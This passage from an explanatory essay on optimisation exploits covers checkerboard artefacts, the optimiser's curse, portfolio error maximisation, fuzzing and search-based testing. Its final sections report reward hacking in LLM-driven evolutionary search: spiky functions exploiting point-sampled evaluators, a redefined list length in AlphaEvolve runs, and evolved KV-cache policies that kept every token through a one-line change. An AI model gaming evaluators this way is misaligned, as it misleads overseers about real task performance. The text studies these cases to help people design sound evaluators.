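$$\widehat{\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_k}} = \frac{1}{\rho_k\sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_i}, \qquad H_i = r_{\min} - \text{distance}(k,i)$$

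Neighbouring squares then get similar values, so an alternating pattern is unlikely to form. The filter steers the search away from designs that the evaluator scores wrongly, but it doesn't correct the stiffness calculation, so a checkerboard would still score well if someone submitted one. Sigmund and Petersson admitted that the filter had no theoretical justification at the time. In *Filters*, Bourdin describes how he later applied the averaging to the physical equations themselves, which made it part of the evaluator. He could then prove that a best design exists and that finer grids approach it.

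Some programs only smoothed the final picture. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the underlying problem, which is that the optimiser placed the material according to a false stiffness.

Finer grids cause another problem that looks similar. A beam design with 5,400 squares had many more thin bars than one with 600. The extra bars reflect a real gain rather than a numerical error, because dividing the same material around more holes generally makes a structure more efficient. The score leaves out the difficulty of manufacturing thousands of tiny bars. The filter helps here too, since $r_{\min}$ in effect sets a minimum width.

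Topology optimisation is not exact in the way that linear programming is. Sigmund and Petersson stress that it has many local optima, and small changes to the settings can produce very different designs. An optimiser can evidently arrive at a checkerboard without reaching the best possible score. The flaw is also still present in current software. The manual for the commercial program Tosca, SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, shows a beam with checkerboard areas to explain why the filter is there.

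### The optimiser's curse

The checkerboard's stiffness is wrong by the same amount every time, but an optimiser can also select overestimates when the errors are random and average zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, traces the name for this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

Suppose option $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and estimated value $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where each error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Let $s$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. By definition $V_s \ge V_b$ and $\mu_b \ge \mu_s$, so on average

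$$E[V_s] \;\ge\; E[V_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_s]$$

On average, the winning estimate is therefore too high or, at best, exactly right, although no individual estimate is biased. Selection creates the bias, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to win.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all $n$ options have the same true value and independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner's overstatement is then just the largest of $n$ errors. If $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and $\varphi$ is its density, all $n$ errors are below $z\sigma$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

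$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

| Options | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

Increasing the number of options from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the overstatement, because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. If extreme errors were more likely, the overstatement would grow faster with the number of options.

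The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the true values are one unit apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the overstatement is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The original paper gave the first overstatement as 0.22 because of a simulation mistake that a reader noticed.

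If all the options have the same true value, the curse causes disappointment but no loss. It becomes harmful when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a company knows that one project is worth exactly 1. Its other projects are worth 0, but the company has only estimates of their value, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With one such project, the company wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten, it chooses a worthless project 82% of the time, and with a hundred, almost always. Considering more candidates makes the result worse, as in Wahi's example of repeated draws, but here the scoring has no specific defect.

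Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust each estimate before choosing. If the true values of similar projects vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and both values and errors are normal, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The noisier the estimate, the closer this adjustment moves it to the mean. If $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are right, the adjusted estimate equals the option's average true value given the evidence, so choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate does not lead to disappointment on average. When all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same $m$ and $\tau$, the adjustment corrects the expected values without changing the ranking.

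None of this would remove a checkerboard. Scoring the winner again with fresh measurements can distinguish random error from a fixed flaw. If luck was the cause, the new score will on average equal the true value. A second calculation with the same elements would give the checkerboard the same false stiffness, and only a better model or a physical test would reveal the error. The evolved circuit that won on one lucky count of its pulses did so partly because of random error, which is why its later counts missed the target. Dantzig's vinegar is an intermediate case, because the wrong number was the same in every run but probably would not have appeared in a second table of foods. Checking every number in the table would not have revealed the missing salt limit.

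### Portfolios that magnify errors

Investors face a difficult version of the curse because they can bet on the differences between estimates. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method of 1952 chooses a portfolio by balancing its expected return against its risk. Let $\mu$ list the expected returns of the assets above a risk-free rate, and let $\Sigma$ be the table of their variances and covariances, which record how much the returns vary and how far they move together. The best shares of the portfolio are then proportional to

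$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The formula is exact if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are exact, but investors have to estimate both. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximise the effects of estimation errors, and that it can do worse than dividing the money equally. *Can Optimizers Think*, from Michaud's firm New Frontier Advisors, explains that the method gives too much weight to assets with high estimated returns, low estimated risk and low or negative estimated correlations. Those are the assets whose merits the data are most likely to have overstated.

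DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example with two assets. Both really return 8% a year with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%. Apart from a common factor, the formula gives

$$9 - 0.99\times 8 = 1.08, \qquad 8 - 0.99\times 9 = -0.91$$

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing and selling the second to buy more of the first. The investor expects a return of 14.4%, but the true return is still 8% and the volatility rises to about 26%. The two assets move together so closely that the optimiser treats a one-point difference in return as an almost riskless profit.

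If the investor cannot sell borrowed assets, the same error leads the optimiser to put all the money into the first asset. The true return is again 8%, and the volatility is 20% instead of 19.95%. The ban on selling borrowed assets makes the error almost harmless, much as a diet with only three bouillon cubes would have done Dantzig little harm.

To test how much such errors matter in practice, DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 portfolio models with equal weighting on seven sets of monthly returns. In their main tests, they estimated each month's inputs from the previous 120 months and recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The plain mean-variance method had these monthly ratios on three of the data sets:

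| Data | Optimised, scored on the data used to choose it | Optimised, scored on later months | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

Equal weighting, which involves no search, beat the exact optimum in later months. Some of the recommended portfolios were absurd, with the weight on a world index ranging from about −80,000% to +256,000% for the international data.

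Adjusting the estimated returns towards a common mean helped only slightly, because the resulting portfolios were still extreme. Ignoring the estimated returns and minimising risk worked better, especially with a ban on selling borrowed assets. None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting, and this conclusion remained in the published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009).

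They also worked out how much data the optimiser would need. If the investor knows the risks and has to estimate only the returns of $N$ assets from $M$ months of data, mean-variance choice is expected to win when

$$M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{\text{equal}}^2}$$

Here $S_*$ is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and $S_{\text{equal}}$ is that of equal weighting. If these ratios are 0.15 and 0.12, 25 assets would need about 3,100 months of data. Using values based on the US stock market, and with the risks unknown as well, DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that 25 assets need more than 3,000 months (250 years) and 50 assets more than 6,000 (500 years). Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

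Markets also change over time, which could explain some of the poor results on later months. However, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the more elaborate models also needed very long records when tested on simulated returns, so estimation error alone can cause much of the poor performance. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal weighting was still hard to beat.

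Some practitioners think the problem is exaggerated. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of a book for investors, accepts that optimisers favour overestimated assets but calls it a fallacy that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to errors. Mark Kritzman had dismissed the charge as hype in 2006, using one portfolio of eight countries' stock indexes and another of four very different indexes. Michaud's *Comment on Kritzman* (2019) reran both with simulated estimation errors. In the eight-country case, the optimised portfolio's average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to 0.30, below the 0.35 of equal weighting. In the four-index case, the errors substantially reduced the optimised portfolio's average utility to an investor, bringing it close to that of equal weighting. Michaud sells a rival method and so has an interest in the outcome.

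Better estimates can reverse the comparison. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from mean-variance optimisation, after transaction costs and in tests on later data. These investors did even better when they considered more assets, because the extra estimates contained real information as well as noise.

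## Fuzzing and search-based software testing

Software testers search for errors deliberately, unlike George Dantzig, who came across the errors in his food data while looking for a diet. Their best-known tool is the fuzzer, which runs a program on many random or mutated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Fuzzers have found tens of thousands of flaws without any information about what the programs were for. They also provide figures on how much search it takes to reach a flaw, which most of the other cases lack. But testers want to make the program crash, so an input that does this is not an exploit of their objective, and the evidence bears on gaming only indirectly.

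### Random characters and Unix utilities

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace their project to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and several basic programs crashed instead of printing an error message.

The researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, such as text editors and compilers, on seven versions of Unix. The streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long. Some contained only printable characters and others contained any character, with or without the zero byte that marks the end of text in C. A utility failed if it crashed or hung. They did not check whether its output was right, so a utility that printed nonsense passed as long as it exited normally.

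On the six systems where they tested more than one program, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed. The lowest rate was on IBM's AIX, where 12 of 49 failed even though the system had been through commercial product testing. One of the most common mistakes was to store incoming characters in a fixed amount of memory without checking whether they would fit. A worm that spread across the internet in 1988 had exploited the same mistake to break into computers.

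A crash in the C shell, a program that runs typed commands, had a more indirect cause. The random characters included the string `!o%8f`. In the C shell, an exclamation mark repeats the last command that began with the characters after it. No earlier command matched, so the shell put the characters into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine. That routine treats `%8f` as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. The shell had not supplied a number, and it crashed. The researchers then wrote a variant by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which made most versions of the shell print spaces, apparently forever.

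A particular string of five printable characters starts at about one position in 7.7 billion in a random stream, and the longest streams had 100,000 characters. A great many similar strings could therefore probably trigger the shell's flaw. This kind of random testing mostly finds flaws that a fairly large share of inputs can trigger.

Miller repeated the test several times. In 1995 Miller, Koski and colleagues found that the systems they could compare had improved, and that the free GNU and Linux utilities were more reliable than the commercial ones. In the latest repeat, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, found higher failure rates than in the earlier tests of Linux and MacOS:

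| System | Test | Utilities that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 1995 | 9% |
| MacOS | 2006 | 7% |
| Linux | 2020 | 12% (9 of 74) |
| MacOS | 2020 | 16% (12 of 76) |
| FreeBSD | 2020 | 19% (15 of 78) |

Part of the increase comes from a stronger search, so it does not necessarily mean that the software got worse. The earlier studies used inputs of up to 100,000 characters, and the 2020 study went up to about 100 million. Three of the nine Linux utilities that failed did so only on inputs of more than a million characters. Without them, the failure rate would be about 8%, slightly lower than in 1995.

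Some of the bugs had been in the code for about 25 years. The utility `look` hung on FreeBSD if the first byte of its file was zero. GenProg had "repaired" this same utility by making it exit immediately.

Three of 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, also counted as failures. One was `ptx`, an indexing tool whose running time grew with the square of the line's length. On a line of 93 million characters, it had done 22% of the work after 34 hours. Miller and colleagues concede that this was technically not a hang, since the program would have finished after about 155 hours. A tester's definition of failure is also a proxy, and some inputs meet it without revealing the kind of fault the tester was looking for.

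### Feedback from coverage

The original fuzz program learned nothing from one input that could help with the next. Most current fuzzers use feedback, usually in the form of coverage, which is a record of the parts of the program that an input caused to run. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two popular tools of this kind, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer. Both work roughly as follows:

1. Add instructions to the program under test that record every branch it takes, where a branch is one of the paths it can follow at a decision.
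2. Start with a collection of sample inputs.
3. Pick an input from the collection and change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or inserting a few bytes.
4. Run the program on the changed input.
5. If the program crashes, save the input and report it.
6. If the input reached a new branch, or took a known branch noticeably more often than before, add it to the collection.
7. Go back to step 3.

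Coverage-guided fuzzing is a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are test inputs. The fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code, even if nothing goes wrong there, and then mutates it to explore that code further.

Some arithmetic shows how much the feedback can matter. If each random input triggers a flaw with probability $p$, the first hit takes $1/p$ inputs on average. At 10,000 inputs a second, a flaw that one input in $10^8$ triggers takes

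$$\frac{10^8}{10^4} = 10^4 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.8 \text{ hours}$$

Suppose a program misbehaves only when eight bytes of the input match one exact value. There are $256^8 \approx 1.8\times 10^{19}$ possible values, so a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random inputs per second without feedback would take about 58 million years on average to find the right one.

But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, and each correct byte leads to a new branch, the fuzzer can keep the first correct byte while it varies the second. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that works through them in order needs at most

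$$8\times 256 = 2{,}048 \text{ trials}$$

which take about a fifth of a second. A fuzzer that changes a random byte to a random value, always starting from the best input so far, needs 2,048 trials on average for each byte and about 16,000 in all. That is still less than two seconds.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all eight bytes at once, because an input with seven correct bytes then takes the same branch as one with none. GenProg's score had the same problem. LibFuzzer can avoid this problem by also recording the values the program compares, which gives partial credit for a near match.

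Google has run fuzzers on other people's open-source software since December 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to its project page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

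These totals show that flaws are common even in widely used software, but they also depend on feedback. Without it, a fuzzer trying 10 trillion inputs a day would take about 5,000 years on average to hit one exact eight-byte value by chance.

### The rising cost of new flaws

Böhme and Falk ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, to find out what a fuzzer gains from extra machines. With enough machines, a fuzzer could find known flaws again quickly. In one set of 25 programs, LibFuzzer took five hours and forty minutes to expose a given number of vulnerabilities on one machine, and would have taken less than a minute on 512.

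To find a steadily growing number of new flaws in the same time, a tester has to keep multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on a hundred times as many machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. An attacker would then need a hundred times as many machines as Google used to find another five in a month.

Their explanation starts from a fuzzer without feedback. If one input triggers flaw $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different flaws after $n$ inputs is

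$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Each term stays close to 0 until $n$ approaches $1/p_i$, and then rises to 1. Suppose, for example, that a program has three flaws at each of the following levels, and that the fuzzer tries 10,000 inputs a second:

| Inputs that trigger each flaw | Average time to find it |
|---|---|
| 1 in $10^8$ | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in $10^9$ | 28 hours |
| 1 in $10^{10}$ | 12 days |
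| 1 in $10^{11}$ | 116 days |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 3.2 years |

Every tenfold increase in search then adds three flaws. Real flaws may not be spread so evenly, and the formula does not describe fuzzers with feedback, which produced the measurements. Even so, the measurements suggest a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which coverage also grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

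Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs, assuming that machines share every useful input immediately and without overhead. The pattern also did not hold for three of six programs that they tested with AFL, where even multiplying the machines did not produce a steady gain. With libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, coverage suddenly began to rise faster, and a three-month run showed two phases with different slopes. A fuzzer that gets past one obstacle may then reach a lot of new code.

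*UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a system that coordinates many fuzzers and speeds up by a larger factor than the number of machines. The paper says this might threaten Böhme and Falk's rule. It does show that good coordination can make rediscovery take less computation than the rule implies. But a constant speed-up only moves a fuzzer some way down the table, and the next level still takes ten times as long.

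More search exposes more flaws, as the strong claim predicts, but because the growth is logarithmic, a search two or three times as strong will often expose nothing new. If a fuzzer stops finding flaws, the remaining ones are rare among the inputs it generates. A tool that generates inputs differently has different values of $p_i$ and may find some of those flaws quickly.

### Csmith and a compiler with a proof

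A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor, can crash, which is easy to recognise, or it can fail silently by producing instructions that compute the wrong answer. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for both kinds of failure with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

Each generated program ends by printing a number that depends on the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong. This method needs no list of correct answers, but it would miss an error that all the compilers shared.

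Comparing compilers would also raise false alarms if Csmith generated programs carelessly. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour, such as dividing by zero, for which it defines no result, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose among several. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree about a program that contains such behaviour. A search that rewarded disagreement would soon collect these programs, which would be exploits because they would score well without revealing a bug. Csmith avoids them by analysing each piece of code as it generates it and by adding run-time checks.

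Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly. One version of GCC compiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true.

Csmith does not learn from its results, so its success depended heavily on the choice of what to generate. The researchers tuned 80 probabilities by hand until the programs contained a good mixture of features. In a week-long comparison with four earlier generators, Csmith found 86 distinct crash errors and the others each found between 9 and 33.

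Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of GCC's code that ran only from 75.13% to 75.58%, so coverage could not explain Csmith's success. Many of the bugs were evidently in code that the existing tests already ran, but with more ordinary combinations of features. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of whether code is sound, though it is useful for guiding a fuzzer.

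Yang and colleagues also point out that a compiler's developers could easily reduce its crash rate to zero by removing the error messages and always reporting success. GenProg's faulty harness had rewarded much the same thing.

Unlike the other compilers, CompCert had a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, the part that first reads a program, which the proof did not cover at the time. Csmith also exposed a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor on which the proof relied. The description omitted that a certain instruction can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and CompCert generated one containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

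After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no bugs in the optimising stages that the proof covered. Every other compiler had bugs in those stages. This fits the narrower version of the strong claim, since extra search can't expose flaws that the proof had apparently removed. The remaining flaws were in code that the proof didn't cover and in the assumptions it relied on.

### Old flaws that fuzzers could not reach

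To test a library, a fuzzer needs a fuzz target, also called a harness, which is a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the library. If no target calls a piece of code, or if the target is broken, the fuzzer has no chance of triggering a flaw there, however many machines it runs on.

In 2023 Google began using language models to write fuzz targets. The Hacker News (2024) reported that these targets had exposed 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The OpenSSL flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google said the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. The language model wrote a target that reached the flawed code, and ordinary fuzzing then found an input that triggered the flaw.

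FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, a 2026 update from a bug-hunting project, describes a similar case. The project had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, most of them found by auditing the harnesses that OSS-Fuzz uses. Repairing a broken harness for OpenSSL exposed a minor 25-year-old error that made the library read past the end of a block of memory. Years of fuzzing had missed the error because the fuzzer could not reach it.

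AI systems can also look for flaws by reading the code, which often contains the eight-byte value that a fuzzer would need millions of years to guess. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had used 14. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge. These totals don't show how many of the flaws fuzzers had tried and failed to find, so the two OpenSSL cases are better evidence on that point.

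Fuzzing still has the clear advantage of producing almost no false alarms, since every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that AI scanners often have a high false-alarm rate, and that running the strongest models continuously on large projects is too expensive for most. Google now passes the crashes from OSS-Fuzz to an AI agent, CodeMender, which writes a patch. The system checks that the crash no longer occurs and that the project's tests still pass. This is close to GenProg's criterion, and it could likewise accept patches that remove a feature. For now, Google's engineers also review each patch before a project receives it.

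### Searches that reward failure

Coverage leads a fuzzer to new code but doesn't indicate whether a failure is near. Search-based testing uses a score that does. For example, to make a program take the branch for $x = 1{,}000{,}000$, a tester can score each input by the distance between $x$ and 1,000,000, so that an input that brings $x$ closer gets a better score even if the program doesn't take the branch.

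An exploit led Robert Feldt to search-based testing. According to Lehman and colleagues, in 1997 he used genetic programming to evolve a control program for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. The score penalised heavy loads on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a hard problem, but the search quickly produced programs with almost perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

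When he investigated, he found that these programs braked with enormous force. The calculated force was too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator registered no load. With 16 bits, for instance, the largest value a computer can store is 65,535, and a force of 65,536 comes out as 0. The worst score is then right next to the best, with no gradual path between them. Random early programs with very large outputs could still cause the rollover by chance, which may be why the exploit appeared so soon.

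Feldt had been looking for a safe way to stop an aircraft and instead found a bug in his simulator. Lehman and colleagues write that this experience led to ideas about using evolution to test software and work out a system's requirements, and that these ideas became important early work in the field. An engineer who already suspects that a simulator has bugs can use the same search to look for them by deliberately rewarding strange behaviour.

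Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener did this for an automated parking system at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Their candidates were parking situations, with details such as the size of the space and the car's starting position. A simulator ran the parking system in each one, and the score was based on how close the car came to an obstacle. The evolutionary algorithm favoured those with the smallest distances and eventually found some in which the car would have hit something.

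Measuring the distance makes the search much more efficient than recording only whether there was a collision. If collisions are rare, almost every random situation gets the same result, so there is no basis for selecting one over another. With distances, missing a wall by 20 cm ranks above missing it by 50 cm, and a small change to the closer miss may produce a collision. The distance plays the same role as the separate bytes in the fuzzing example.

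A search can also look for a sequence of events. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated the advice by dynamic programming, an exact method that works backwards from possible outcomes through a model of how aircraft move. The quality of the advice depends on the model's accuracy, so engineers had to look for encounters in which the advice failed.

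Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for such encounters with Monte Carlo tree search. This planner builds a tree of possible event sequences, tries random continuations and returns more often to the branches that have scored well. It controlled the chance events in a simulator, such as how the pilots manoeuvred. The goal was a near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In outline, the score was

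$$\sum_t \log P(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if there is a near-collision}\\ -d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $P(x_t)$ is the probability of the chance event at time $t$, $R$ is a reward and $d$ is how far the aircraft were from a near-collision at their closest. The first term is higher when the events are more likely. Ten events that each have a probability of one half contribute about −7 in total, while ten with a probability of one tenth contribute about −23.

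Without that term, the search could score well with far-fetched encounters, such as one in which both pilots keep doing the opposite of what the system advises. These would be real near-collisions in the simulator, but engineers would learn little about ACAS X from them. This shows that a score for finding failures can have gaps, as other scores can. With the full score, the tree search found near-collisions involving a prototype of the system, and it was significantly better than random simulation at finding both near-collisions in general and likely ones.

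### Looking for flaws and meeting them

All these tools except Feldt's original program were designed to find flaws. Their success shows that flaws are common in real software and that a search can find many of them without understanding the code. It does not show that a search for something else will find them, because that also requires the flaw to raise the score the search is trying to increase.

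Most crashes would not help a search with another goal. If a simulator crashes while testing a walking robot, the robot usually gets no score and leaves no descendants. A crash helps only when the evaluator handles it badly, as happened with the tic-tac-toe players and GenProg's PHP patches. Fuzzers rarely record whether a failure could have helped such a search, so their totals do not give a rate of gaming.

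Fuzzers also try far more candidates than the evolutionary searches in the classic stories. A fuzzer testing 10,000 inputs a second takes 2.4 seconds to try 24,000 candidates, the number of creatures in one of Sims's runs. If one random creature in $10^8$ triggered some flaw in the simulator, a run of that size would have only about a 0.02% chance of hitting it by luck. The evolutionary searches may therefore have been too small to find much of what OSS-Fuzz finds.

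But selection moves those searches away from random sampling and towards extreme candidates, such as very tall creatures or very fast twitches, where people seldom test their simulators. When every step towards a flaw scores a little higher, as it did for Sims's falling towers, the search reaches the flaw gradually, just as a fuzzer works through the eight bytes. A task score can therefore make some flaws far easier to reach than random testing would suggest, without helping the search find most of the others. Playfun found the stomping bug in Super Mario Bros. this way, while searching for progress through the level.

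Feldt's case links the two kinds of search, because the overflow was a failure for someone who wanted a brake but would have been a success for a tester. The search found this flaw in the simulator without being instructed to look for it. One case can't show how often this happens, but a researcher could measure it by running the same evolutionary algorithm on the same simulator twice, scoring the first run on the task and the second on finding simulator errors, such as energy that appears from nowhere. The measure would be the share of errors from the second run that also appear in the highest-scoring solutions from the first.

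## Evolutionary search with a language model writing the variations

Sims's creatures, Thompson's circuits and GenProg's patches changed at random between generations. In several newer systems, a language model writes the changes, while selection works as before. These systems contain a large neural network, so they can't support the claim that exploits occur without one. But they can help show what happens to gaming when the variations improve and the scoring loop stays the same.

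### How AlphaEvolve works

The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, starting with a few simple ones. The generator, a language model, receives some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions. The evaluator, ordinary code usually written by the user, runs each new program and returns a score. High-scoring programs become the parents of later ones.

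In most of the experiments, each program searched for a mathematical object instead of building one directly. It had a fixed time (100 seconds, say) to improve on the best object so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of objects.

So two searches run against the same evaluator. The language model typically tries thousands of programs, and each program may try millions of objects. A numerical optimiser inside one of the programs can find a flaw in the scoring even if the language model wrote nothing aimed at it.

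### A check with gaps between its points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up of a problem instead of genuine solutions. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Others checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier, their word for the checking code, is critical to the quality of the results.

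One of their problems can be used to show how checking at separate points goes wrong. It concerns functions $f$ that are never negative, and asks how small this ratio can be:

$$R(f) = \frac{\displaystyle\max_{-1/2\le t\le 1/2}\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\left(\displaystyle\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

A function that equals 1 between −1/4 and 1/4, and 0 elsewhere, has a ratio of 2. The smallest known ratio was about 1.510 until AlphaEvolve found a function with a ratio of about 1.503. Mathematicians have proved that no function can have a ratio below 1.28.

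An evaluator might calculate the top integral only at $t = 0, \pm 0.01, \pm 0.02$ and so on. Suppose a program submits a spike that is 1,000 high between $x = 0.102$ and $x = 0.103$, and zero elsewhere. The spike's area is 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The top integral is zero except when $t$ lies between 0.204 and 0.206, where it rises to 1,000. The evaluator gets zero at both 0.20 and 0.21, so it reports a ratio of 0, which is a perfect score, even though the true ratio is 1,000, which is very bad.

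A narrower spike could still exploit a finer grid. A better fix is to accept only functions made of steps of equal width. The graph of the integral against $t$ then consists of straight lines that can change direction only at points one step width apart, so checking those points gives the exact maximum. Any ratio below the proven limit of 1.28 must also be an error, but checking for this would miss a function that scored 1.45 when its true ratio was 1.55.

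A formal proof leaves no gaps. In another problem, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction, and the evaluator tested each construction on many prime numbers. For one three-dimensional construction, a second AI system derived a proof for an infinite class of primes, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a proof checker. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for the third system to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

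### A list with its own idea of length

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

These programs are written in Python, where the standard length function runs code that belongs to the object it measures. A program can define a new kind of list in which this code returns any number. If an evaluator rewards long lists of points, for example, the function could return a million for a list that contains one point.

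AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator, but the evaluator ran code that came with the candidate. Eurisko's protected layer had a similar limitation. GenProg's PHP patches are even closer, since they could change the language that PHP's test script was written in. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain data, such as numbers in a text file, and building the list itself.

The mathematicians also had an automatic critic, a language model that checked each experiment's design before the run for weaknesses the AlphaEvolve team had already met. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at catching common exploits, but that others still often emerged during the run. They do not report how many exploits occurred with and without the critic, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their support tools is limited. A critic that looks for known weaknesses is likely to do worst on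 new ones, such as an unusual way of redefining a list.

The participants therefore started short runs, looked at the results, changed the scoring and started again. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

Giving partial credit guides a search, but it also rewards candidates that don't do the task. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible, and a score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. The participant asked about partial credit, but pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

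### Five missing characters

When a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers write eviction policies that discard the less useful entries. Poudel, Wu and colleagues evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve (*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, 2026). Each candidate policy scored every token and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well a language model did on long-text tasks with the reduced cache.

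In one set of four runs, two produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The score with nothing discarded was 95.7. When the researchers examined the two policies, they found that both kept every token. The difference was in one line:

```
before:   return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
after:    return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

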